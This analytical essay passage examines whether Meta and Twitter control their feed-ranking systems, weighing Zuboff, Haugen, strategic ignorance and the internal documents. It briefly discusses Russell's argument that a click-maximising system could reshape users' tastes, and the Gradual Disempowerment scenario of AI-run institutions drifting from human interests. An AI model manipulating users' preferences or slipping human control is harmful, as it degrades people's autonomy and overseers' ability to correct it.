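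Pressure on research also came from Zuckerberg. In 2021, the year of Haugen's leak, he wrote in an email that recent events had led him to consider changing how the company approached research on social issues. Particle.news' *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta's Social-Issue Research* reports that staff discussed closing some teams, sending the work to outsiders, or centralising control over who could see it, and preferred the last. Meta says it remains committed to transparent research. Zuckerberg contrasted Meta with Apple, and he had a point about incentives, because a company that does not study the harm it does avoids producing evidence its opponents can use in court.

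Documents made public in October 2026 also show that Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study social media's effect on teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. They record a goal of getting academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who blames social media for declining mental health. Slashdot's *Meta Discussed 'Whisper Strategy' to Discredit Social Media Critic Jonathan Haidt* (2026) quotes the Guardian's account of minutes from March 2023, which attribute the goal to "Curtiss", apparently Curtiss Cobb, then Meta's vice president of research. The Guardian said it wasn't clear whether Meta had acted on the idea.

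Candice Odgers and Andrew Gelman, two academics named in the coverage, have said that Meta never approached them about Haidt. Heer (2026) points out in *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt* that Meta may have tried to sway academics and that Haidt's research may also be weaker than he believes. Meta could test whether he was right by running experiments that he could not. If it refused to run them while planning how to discredit him, that would be strong evidence that it chose not to know.

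The refusals are harder to judge. A company has to turn down some proposals, and a study can be badly designed or duplicate another. It would help to know who proposed each study, who rejected it and what reason they gave. Volichenko testified that someone had told him the well-being team existed mainly to protect the company in lawsuits, and that everything he saw seemed to support this. That is one employee's impression, formed over about a year, but rejected proposals with a lawyer's comments on them would be evidence for it.

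### Records of who opened a document

Most disputes about what leaders knew are about whether a finding reached them. Shortly before the Oakland trial, a federal magistrate judge ordered Meta to produce "collaborator" and "viewer" metadata for dozens of trial exhibits, according to Law360's *Meta Must Produce Collaborator Metadata In Addiction Suits*. Such records would normally show who worked on a file, who opened it, and when.

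For the July 2023 presentation, records of this kind would be most useful alongside the successive versions of the slides:

| What the records show | What probably follows |
|---|---|
| Mosseri opened a version from before the lawyer's edit | He had the figures in front of him, and the edit changed only the final document |
| He opened the edited version and then a linked report | The edit didn't keep the figures from him |
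| He opened the edited version and no linked report | He didn't know the figures unless someone told him |
| Only his assistants opened the reports | His office had the figures, and the assistants would have to testify about what they passed on |

The records don't show whether a person read a file after opening it or saw it on a colleague's screen. They also wouldn't include Fogu's spoken account of the figures. They are therefore better evidence against a claim of ignorance than for one. If Mosseri had opened the report twice in a week, his ignorance would be hard to believe, but if he had never opened it, he might still have heard the figures at a meeting.

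The same kind of record could settle some older questions about ranking. In November 2018 a Facebook researcher wrote a memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?", and the next year the company decided not to treat the angry reaction differently from the others. A list of who had opened the memo by then would show whether the decision-makers had seen the evidence.

Viewing records could also show whether Meta's executives started to avoid research on harm. If they opened it regularly until September 2021 and hardly ever afterwards, they were probably avoiding it. The records would need comparing with the files' access settings, because centralising research could have locked the executives out and caused the same drop.

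## Whether an owner can control a system it does not understand

Records of who opened a report may show what an executive knew, but not how much an executive has to know to control a ranking system. Someone who has never looked inside a model can still decide what the company uses it for, and an engineer who understands the model well may have no say in that decision. Anyone who treats the internal documents as proof that a firm had or lost control is assuming something about what control requires.

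### Zuboff's theory of surveillance capitalism

The most developed theory behind the owner-control reading comes from sociologist Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She argues that companies such as Google and Facebook turn people's experience into data, use the data to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to businesses that want to influence them. *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* (Zuboff 2022) describes this as a cycle that runs from engagement to data to predictions to revenue. Ranking matters at the start of the cycle because a feed that holds people's attention gives the company more behaviour to record.

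Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism a "puppet master" and the network of devices and software its puppet. The puppet master is an economic system, so the theory isn't mainly about Mark Zuckerberg's personal power. *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (Zuboff, 2019) compares technology to bone and muscle, and the economic system to the tissue that sets them in motion. In October 2021, while newspapers were covering Haugen's files, Zuboff objected to coverage that treated the subject as "a Facebook problem" (*Frances Haugen exposes Facebook*, The Daily Targum, 2021). A month later, she wrote in *You Are the Object of a Secret Extraction Operation* (2021) that Facebook might change its name or leaders but would not voluntarily change its economics.

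Zuboff calls the owners' attitude to content "radical indifference". In her account, the company needs people to stay engaged and doesn't care what engages them, because checking whether posts are true or kind would slow the flow of data. Facebook's 2018 point system fits this description well, since it scored comments regardless of their content. Zuboff also cites a leaked memo in which the Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth wrote that anything that connects more people more often is "de facto good", even if someone dies in a terrorist attack as a result. The memo doesn't establish company policy, but it shows that a senior executive had considered this indifference and defended it.

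In its most modest form, the theory requires the firm to know very little. The firm has to pick a measure linked to revenue, build its ranking around that measure, and keep the changes that raise it. Nobody at Facebook has to foresee that a Polish party will turn to attacks, or explain afterwards why it did.

Some of the documents are hard to reconcile even with this version of the theory. Facebook kept protecting MSI after its ranking staff had begun to doubt that it helped growth, and for years it kept a weight on the angry reaction that turned out not to increase activity. A firm guided only by revenue would have dropped both sooner. The theory can account for these cases by allowing for mistakes and habit, but then it explains less of what Facebook did.

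### The claim that owners are certain of the outcome

Zuboff also makes the much larger claim that the large platforms now see too much for an old defence of free markets to cover them. She traces this defence to Adam Smith and the twentieth-century economist Friedrich Hayek. It holds that no one can see the whole of a market, so no one could direct it well, and people should be free to act on the little they know. Zuboff argues that the platforms "know too much to qualify for freedom" because they have replaced the mystery of the market with certainty.

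Her argument relies heavily on what executives have said about their own companies. Zuckerberg boasted that Facebook would know every book, film and song a person had ever consumed. Eric Schmidt of Google said in 2010 that the company could "more or less know what you're thinking about". People who sell advertising have an obvious reason to make such claims.

The internal documents show uncertainty. Facebook's staff never explained the decline in posting in 2017, and the loss of users in India surprised them. Schmidt said in 2017 that it was "very difficult for us to understand truth", a remark that Zuboff quotes against him. A company can predict well which link someone will open without knowing how a country's politics will change when millions of people open it.

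Zuboff could have made the case for regulating the platforms without claiming that they know everything. Smith's argument would not protect them even if they lacked that knowledge. He thought that people who each knew only their own business would together produce a good result that none of them had planned, but Facebook's data scientists described a bad result that nobody had planned.

Zuboff's most dramatic example of control over behaviour is Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, which used Facebook's advertising tools to discourage some groups, especially Black citizens, from voting. She notes that Black turnout fell from 66.6% in 2012 to 59.6% in 2016. But an analysis she cites, using somewhat different figures, found that it fell 5.3 percentage points in swing states and 4.3 points elsewhere. The campaign reportedly concentrated its targeting in swing states. If the two groups of states were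 otherwise alike, the targeting accounts for about one point of the 5.3-point fall in swing states. A likely reason for much of the rest is that Barack Obama was on the ballot in 2012 but not in 2016.

She also reports that in one Milwaukee precinct, only 206 (32%) of the 636 people whom the campaign had marked for "deterrence" voted, but the campaign may have picked people who already seemed unlikely to vote. One percentage point can decide a close state, so the effect could have mattered, but it falls far short of the theory's "guaranteed outcomes". The messages were also paid advertisements, so they are only indirect evidence of how Facebook ranks ordinary posts.

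### What Zuboff made of the Facebook disclosures

Zuboff wrote that the story in Haugen's files was "predicted by the theory of surveillance capitalism". She pictures Zuckerberg at a keyboard made of humanity's collective behaviour, pressing keys to make attitudes rise or fall "at will". Some of her examples are accurate. Facebook did decide how much anger counted in its ranking, it correctly expected many publishers to lose readers, and in November 2020 it raised the reach of mainstream news within days. She also writes that his playing makes political discourse "uglier or more moderate". The files contain good evidence that it turned uglier, but no document shows anyone at Facebook making a country's politics more moderate on demand.

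The same paper also cites the privacy engineers' 2021 memo about Facebook's weak control of its data as confirmation. It concludes that Facebook cannot take the responsibility that lawmakers demand of it and cannot admit this.

The two passages are compatible if owners control how much people engage but nobody controls what people engage with. That position is reasonable and close to what the documents show. But it doesn't fit the keyboard metaphor, because an owner who can't control what people engage with can't choose which attitudes will rise.

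Zuboff also reads too much into the memo. Its figures show why the engineers couldn't trace personal data. Facebook's advertising models used 15,000 features, and producing just one, which recorded whether a user had moved away from their home city, took about 6,000 tables of data. The engineers added that their systems would need "some semantic awareness" of the data in them. Zuboff takes this as an admission that Facebook blindly mixes truth and lies. In a memo about privacy law, the phrase more probably means that the software should identify which tables contain, for example, phone numbers. That ability wouldn't prevent a system from ranking a false story first.

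Her evidence that Facebook's fixes fail is more relevant to ranking. Facebook announced that it would demote groups that repeatedly shared misinformation, and a team of French researchers checked the results. Engagement with particular posts fell, but the groups' total engagement did not decrease over time. If the average post drew less engagement, the groups must have posted more, which partly cancelled the demotion. A comparison group would make the result easier to interpret, since the total might have risen without the demotion.

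Zuboff concludes from cases like this that no repair after the fact can work while the business stays the same, and that "No amount of regulation can turn this spider into a swan". Although she is the leading theorist of owner control, she describes Facebook as less able to correct its system than its own tests suggest. Cutting the downstream term for civic and health posts reduced false content, and setting the angry reaction's weight to zero apparently did too. Her argument is stronger as a prediction that owners will be unwilling to keep fixes that substantially reduce engagement. The condition Zuckerberg set in April 2020 supports that prediction, though Facebook's decision to demote clickbait and other engaging posts is some evidence against it.

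### Haugen's narrower reading

Frances Haugen says Facebook's leaders knew about the harms and chose profit over safety. *Nobody Can See Into Facebook* (2021), an essay from IDDP, an institute at George Washington University, gives the main lesson of her files as "Facebook knows".

Applying this reading to a particular harm requires showing that staff had found the harm, leaders had heard about it, a workable fix existed, and leaders rejected the fix because it would hurt the business. The downstream term comes close to meeting all four conditions. The angry reaction falls short because the recorded reason for leaving its weight alone in 2019 was a reluctance to judge between emotions. The scores that ran into the billions meet even fewer conditions, since nobody is known to have brought executives a fix that they refused.

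Haugen and Zuboff also disagree about what would help. According to Cho, Haugen told the British parliament about ways to slow the spread of posts, such as the warning Twitter shows people who are about to share an article they haven't opened. Haugen also suggested that Facebook could go back to a chronological feed. Proposals like these assume that a company could run much the same business with less harm, which Zuboff denies.

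Haugen's account also allows for ignorance, since she testified that teams communicated poorly. Her claim about profit concerns particular decisions by executives, and it can be true even if the rest of the company was often confused.

### Ranking as the pursuit of a badly chosen goal

Many people who lean towards the loss-of-control reading describe a ranking system as an optimiser, software that searches for whatever scores highest on a chosen measure. The measure stands in for a goal that is harder to count. Facebook wanted friendly conversation, so it rewarded comments, but quarrels also produce plenty of comments. On this account, the system can promote quarrels without anyone intending it, because the measure differs from the goal.

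Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a stronger version of the argument in 2019. He suggested that a system built to maximise clicks can get more clicks by changing users' tastes than by catering to the tastes they already have, because people with more extreme tastes are easier to predict.

Whether a ranking system could do this depends on how far ahead it calculates. Suppose a photo scores 0.51 in Ruth's feed and a quarrelsome article scores 0.45. Seeing the article makes her slightly more argumentative, which raises her chance of commenting on each of the next 100 such articles she sees by 0.1 percentage points. At eight points a comment, that is worth another 100 × 0.001 × 8 = 0.8 points.

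| | Score today | Expected later gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Article | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.25 |

A system that counted the later points would show Ruth the article, while one that scores each post by itself would show her the photo. The formulas that Facebook, Twitter and X are known to have used mostly score each post by itself. Facebook's downstream term did include later effects, but only what other people would do with a post, not how Ruth would change. So these formulas don't directly reward making her more argumentative.

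If a new ranking weight makes people more argumentative, and argumentative people open the app more often, the weight will do better in the company's A/B test, and the team may launch it without learning why. A two-week test would detect only the changes that happen quickly, however. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranked feed moved users' opinions and led them to follow different accounts, which is some evidence that ranking changes people. They did not test whether the new opinions made users easier to predict, which Russell's argument requires.

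Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the idea of a badly chosen goal from one system to a whole society. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well because these institutions needed people to work, pay taxes and pass ideas on. As AI takes over these roles, institutions need people less and may drift away from what people want. This can happen even if no machine seizes power and every AI system does exactly what its operators specified. Competition speeds up the drift, because organisations that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't.

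Kulveit and colleagues' paper is mainly about the future and offers little on platforms. Its section on culture states, without a source, that testing and recommendation algorithms have already made content more and more addictive. They cite Russell's 2019 book for the general point that AI may pursue existing bad incentives more effectively. They also compare future artists who cater to AI audiences with today's creators, who cater to the quirks of recommendation systems. The documents support that comparison quite well, since Jonah Peretti complained to Facebook of much the same pressure.

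The documents give less support to the argument about competition. YouTube, for example, seems to have eventually gained watch time by demoting tabloid-style videos. To support the argument, Kulveit and colleagues would need cases in which a platform fixed a harm, lost users to a rival that hadn't, and then gave up the fix. The documents record many fears of losing engagement, but published accounts of them contain no clear case of this kind.

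### Whether the theory credits software with too much

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, by examining the mechanisms they propose. It notes that such accounts assume that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. Asking for the mechanism is useful with platforms too, because a statement like "the algorithm learned to promote outrage" leaves out the people who gave a long comment 30 points, the tests used to approve the change, and the publishers who rewrote their posts.

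Zuboff makes a similar complaint about Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who had called for scientists to treat the study of collective behaviour as a "crisis discipline". She objects that they repeatedly name technology as the cause of the trouble. If people blame the software, no one has to answer for the decision to use it. In some passages they instead blame engineering decisions made for profit, which she thinks is closer to the truth. Zuboff had argued earlier that capitalism has long hidden inside the "Trojan horse of technology".

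That objection works well against loose talk about algorithms, but it goes too far if it means that the technology explains nothing. A desire for revenue doesn't explain why demotions failed for five months, or why Twitter's engineers couldn't say what had reduced Musk's reach. A good test would be a platform without advertising, such as one run by a public broadcaster or funded by subscriptions, that ranked posts by predicted responses. If it had the same surprises, the method would be largely to blame, while far fewer surprises would support Zuboff's emphasis on the business.

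A firm also still has control when it chooses a bad goal and the system delivers exactly what the metric rewards, because the firm can choose another metric. It lacks control only if nobody can find a better goal, or if it finds one and can't get the system to follow it. Cunningham and colleagues reported that there is no agreed method for choosing weights, which is fairly good evidence that finding a better goal is difficult. But Facebook had found one improvement by 2020 and chose not to apply it everywhere.

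### The uses of not knowing

An owner may also prefer not to know. The sociologist Linsey McGoey told New Humanist that she defines strategic ignorance as "the ability to exploit the unknowns in any environment" to gain or keep power. Psychologists usually define ignorance of this kind more personally. *Homo Ignorans* (Hertwig and Engel, 2016), for example, defines deliberate ignorance as a conscious choice not to seek or use knowledge. McGoey's definition also covers institutions, and it doesn't require that the person who benefits made the choice, so it includes an executive who exploits a gap in the evidence that opened by accident.

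McGoey developed the idea from cases outside technology. *The Logic of Strategic Ignorance* describes ignorance as an asset that helps people deny liability after a crisis and claim expertise when events are unpredictable. One of its cases is a scandal at the French bank Société Générale over the actions of a junior employee. In a passage quoted in Ribbonfarm's *Cooperative Ignorance* (2015), McGoey writes that senior managers benefited most from being able to insist that nobody could have detected the problem. Foresight would have been less useful to them, since anyone who had foreseen the problem would have had to explain why they let it happen.

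According to McGoey's *The Unknowers* (2019), people who deliberately avoided learning of their own illegal acts can't use their ignorance as a legal defence. She writes that courts have known this principle as the "Ostrich Instruction" since the 1860s. She told New Humanist that it is one reason juries convicted executives of the energy company Enron, although their direct part in the fraud wasn't clear. She regards Enron as a rare case and thinks ignorance usually protects rich and powerful people.

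Such ignorance can also start below the leadership. McGoey, in *Strategic unknowns*, calls it a resource for people in power and for those subject to them. An engineer who never asks how a new weight affects politics can't get into trouble for ignoring the answer. Alvesson (2022), in *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, studies organisations in which people ignore warning signs without any single strategy from the leadership. The documents contain signs of both strategic and uncoordinated ignorance. A lawyer's instruction to limit what Adam Mosseri saw looks like strategy, while Twitter seems more likely to have failed to check its holdout for a political tilt because doing so was nobody's job.

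### Whether chosen ignorance makes owner control impossible to refute

An owner-control theorist can use McGoey's work to answer almost any evidence of confusion. If a memo shows that engineers can't explain a ranking effect, the theorist can say that the company profits from the effect and doesn't want to understand it. The theorist can also treat a memo in which engineers do understand the effect as proof that the company knew, but if both memos confirm the theory, neither one tests it.

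McGoey told New Humanist that the most successful cases of strategic ignorance are the ones nobody can detect, so no one knows how often it works. That is a good reason not to assume that companies are innocent, but it isn't evidence of guilt, because if missing documents counted as proof of concealment, no document could refute the theory.

The claim that ignorance serves the owner can be tested against the pattern of what a company knows. If the claim is true, the company should be well informed about things that affect its income and ignorant mostly about things it would rather not know.

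| What the firm did not know | Would the answer have helped its business? | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Why people posted less on Facebook in 2017 | Yes | Looked hard for the cause and never found it |
| Why reliance on MSI cost it users in India | Yes | Noticed within about three months and adjusted the ranking |
| Whether Twitter's ranking favoured one side of politics | Probably not | Didn't look for over three years, then measured it and published the result |
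| Which features led to compulsive use of Facebook | Probably not | Never carried out a proposed audit |
| How giving up Facebook affected people's mood | Probably not | Stopped after a pilot study |

The last two rows fit chosen ignorance, although Meta says it had good scientific reasons for stopping the pilot. The first row is strong evidence against chosen ignorance as a general explanation, because Facebook badly wanted that answer. Twitter's case also fits poorly, because a company trying to avoid the result would be unlikely to publish it.

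Five cases that became public for different reasons can't show how common each kind is. A fair sample would need all of a company's research proposals from some period, with the decision on each and the reason for it. If the company had refused studies of harm much more often than equally expensive studies of growth, chosen ignorance would be the best explanation for many of the gaps. If it had refused both at about the same rate, the gaps would probably be due more to limited time and difficult questions.

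Specific accusations are easier to refute than the theory as a whole. The claim that Mosseri never learned the figures a lawyer removed, for example, would be false if he had opened the linked report. So the theory's defenders can avoid refutation only by refusing to make specific claims, and most of the lawsuits consist of such claims.

### What profiting from a harm proves

Zuboff writes that the technology companies did not set out to destroy society, just as the fossil fuel industry did not set out to destroy the earth. She calls the damage "collateral" but insists that it is "not random". The comparison helps distinguish several things that "control" can mean.

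A factory owner who burns cheap coal can't predict which children in the town will get asthma, or explain why the smoke settles on one street and misses the next. But the owner profits from the coal and still controls the choice of fuel, since they could switch to gas tomorrow.

Profit doesn't prove control either. If a flood closes a factory, a competitor gains from something it neither caused nor expected. Facebook may likewise have gained comments when European political parties turned to attacks, but that doesn't show that anyone at the company planned the attacks or could have stopped them.

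Whether a firm is to blame for the harm its ranking system does depends on whether it knew the general kind of harm to expect and what a less harmful system would have cost. Samidh Chakrabarti, who had led Facebook's civic team, thought the general harm was easy to foresee. In tweets that Zuboff cites, he wrote that treating all engagement equally would invariably amplify misinformation and hate, and he called this "so predictable" that it might be a natural law of social networks. He was writing with hindsight, and if the effect is close to a natural law, a company could foresee the harm and still struggle to prevent it.

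Correcting a ranking system is also harder than the comparison with a factory suggests, because publishers and political parties react when a platform changes a weight, as smoke does not when the owner burns less coal. The groups that Facebook demoted for misinformation, for example, may have responded by posting more. An owner can therefore have complete control over the number in the formula but much less control over the resulting harm.

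### Switching a system off and correcting it

Companies can turn off their ranking systems, but Meta's 2020 experiment showed that doing so replaces one set of effects with another. Correcting a ranking system is harder because someone usually has to know roughly where the unwanted effect comes from.

People who debate autonomous weapons have argued about a similar distinction under the name "meaningful human control". Many of them think it requires, besides an off switch, that the weapon respond to the considerations that matter to the people responsible for it, and that someone understand it well enough to answer for what it does. By that standard, Twitter's engineers had little meaningful control when they boosted Musk's posts in February 2023, because the multiplier applied whether or not anyone wanted to see them, and the engineers hadn't found out why his reach was low.

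Being able to switch a system off still gives its owner some control. An owner who can't correct a harmful system but chooses not to switch it off has decided that its benefits are worth the harm. That may be a reasonable decision, since users do seem to benefit from ranking.

"We can't fix this" may therefore mean different things. Suppose one change would remove a fifth of the abuse in a feed and reduce visits by 0.1%, while another would remove nearly all of it and reduce visits by 10%. An executive might say "we can't" about either. Many people would sympathise if the executive meant the second change, but saying it about the first would be a plain refusal. Outsiders can rarely tell which is meant, because companies seldom publish how much traffic they would lose from the fixes they turn down.

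### What refusing a fix shows

When an executive rejects a fix, it shows that he preferred the system as it was to that fix, given the trade-off he expected and the information he had. It doesn't show that he wanted the harm, that the fix would have worked for everyone as it did in a test, or that he could have prevented the harm in some other way. Zuckerberg's answer about the downstream term in 2020 is good evidence of how he weighed MSI against false posts, but it has no bearing on whether anyone could have found the cause of the failed demotions a year and a half later.

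Several refusals are stronger evidence than one if the reasons are the same. If executives reject a speed limit on reshares, a demotion and a new weight, citing lost engagement each time, it is hard to believe that they were only waiting for a better idea. Facebook had a different reason for refusing to lower the angry reaction's weight, so adding that decision to the others would make the pattern look more commercial than it was. The leaked files also over-represent refused fixes, which is another reason for caution.

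The same care applies when inferring that a company can't control its system. A company that can't explain one effect may understand another well, and a fault that baffles engineers at first may be easy to prevent once they have found it.

### What staff know and what the firm knows

All of these judgements depend on what "the firm" knew, and a firm knows things only through people and records. One employee at Facebook might know that a long comment earns 30 points, and another might know that a party's supporters comment most when it attacks its opponents. Anyone who put the two facts together could predict that the party would attack more. If the two employees never share what they know, nobody at the company can make that prediction, even though the company has all the information it needs.

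Some American courts have added up what different employees knew and treated the total as the company's knowledge. This rule stops a company from escaping blame by dividing up its work, but it overstates the company's foresight, because it credits the company with a prediction that no one made. Counting only what the chief executive knew would credit the company with too little knowledge and reward it for keeping bad news from him.

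A better rule is to count information as the firm's knowledge once it has reached a person with the authority to act on it, or would have reached one if someone at the firm hadn't stopped it. The second condition covers cases where the firm chose not to know. Under this rule, the warnings about the downstream term were Facebook's knowledge by April 2020 at the latest, because Zuckerberg had heard them. The figures that a lawyer had removed from Instagram's slides in 2023 were also the firm's knowledge, whether or not Mosseri heard them.

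According to Cho, Facebook researchers ran an internal experiment in which they created an account for "Carol Smith", an invented conservative mother from North Carolina who followed Fox News and Donald Trump. Within two days, Facebook was recommending groups devoted to QAnon, a conspiracy theory in which she had shown no interest. The researchers had to pose as a user to find out what the software would recommend, which suggests that they couldn't have predicted it from the design. After the experiment, at least a few people at Facebook knew about these recommendations, but whether the company itself knew depends on when their report reached someone who could change them.
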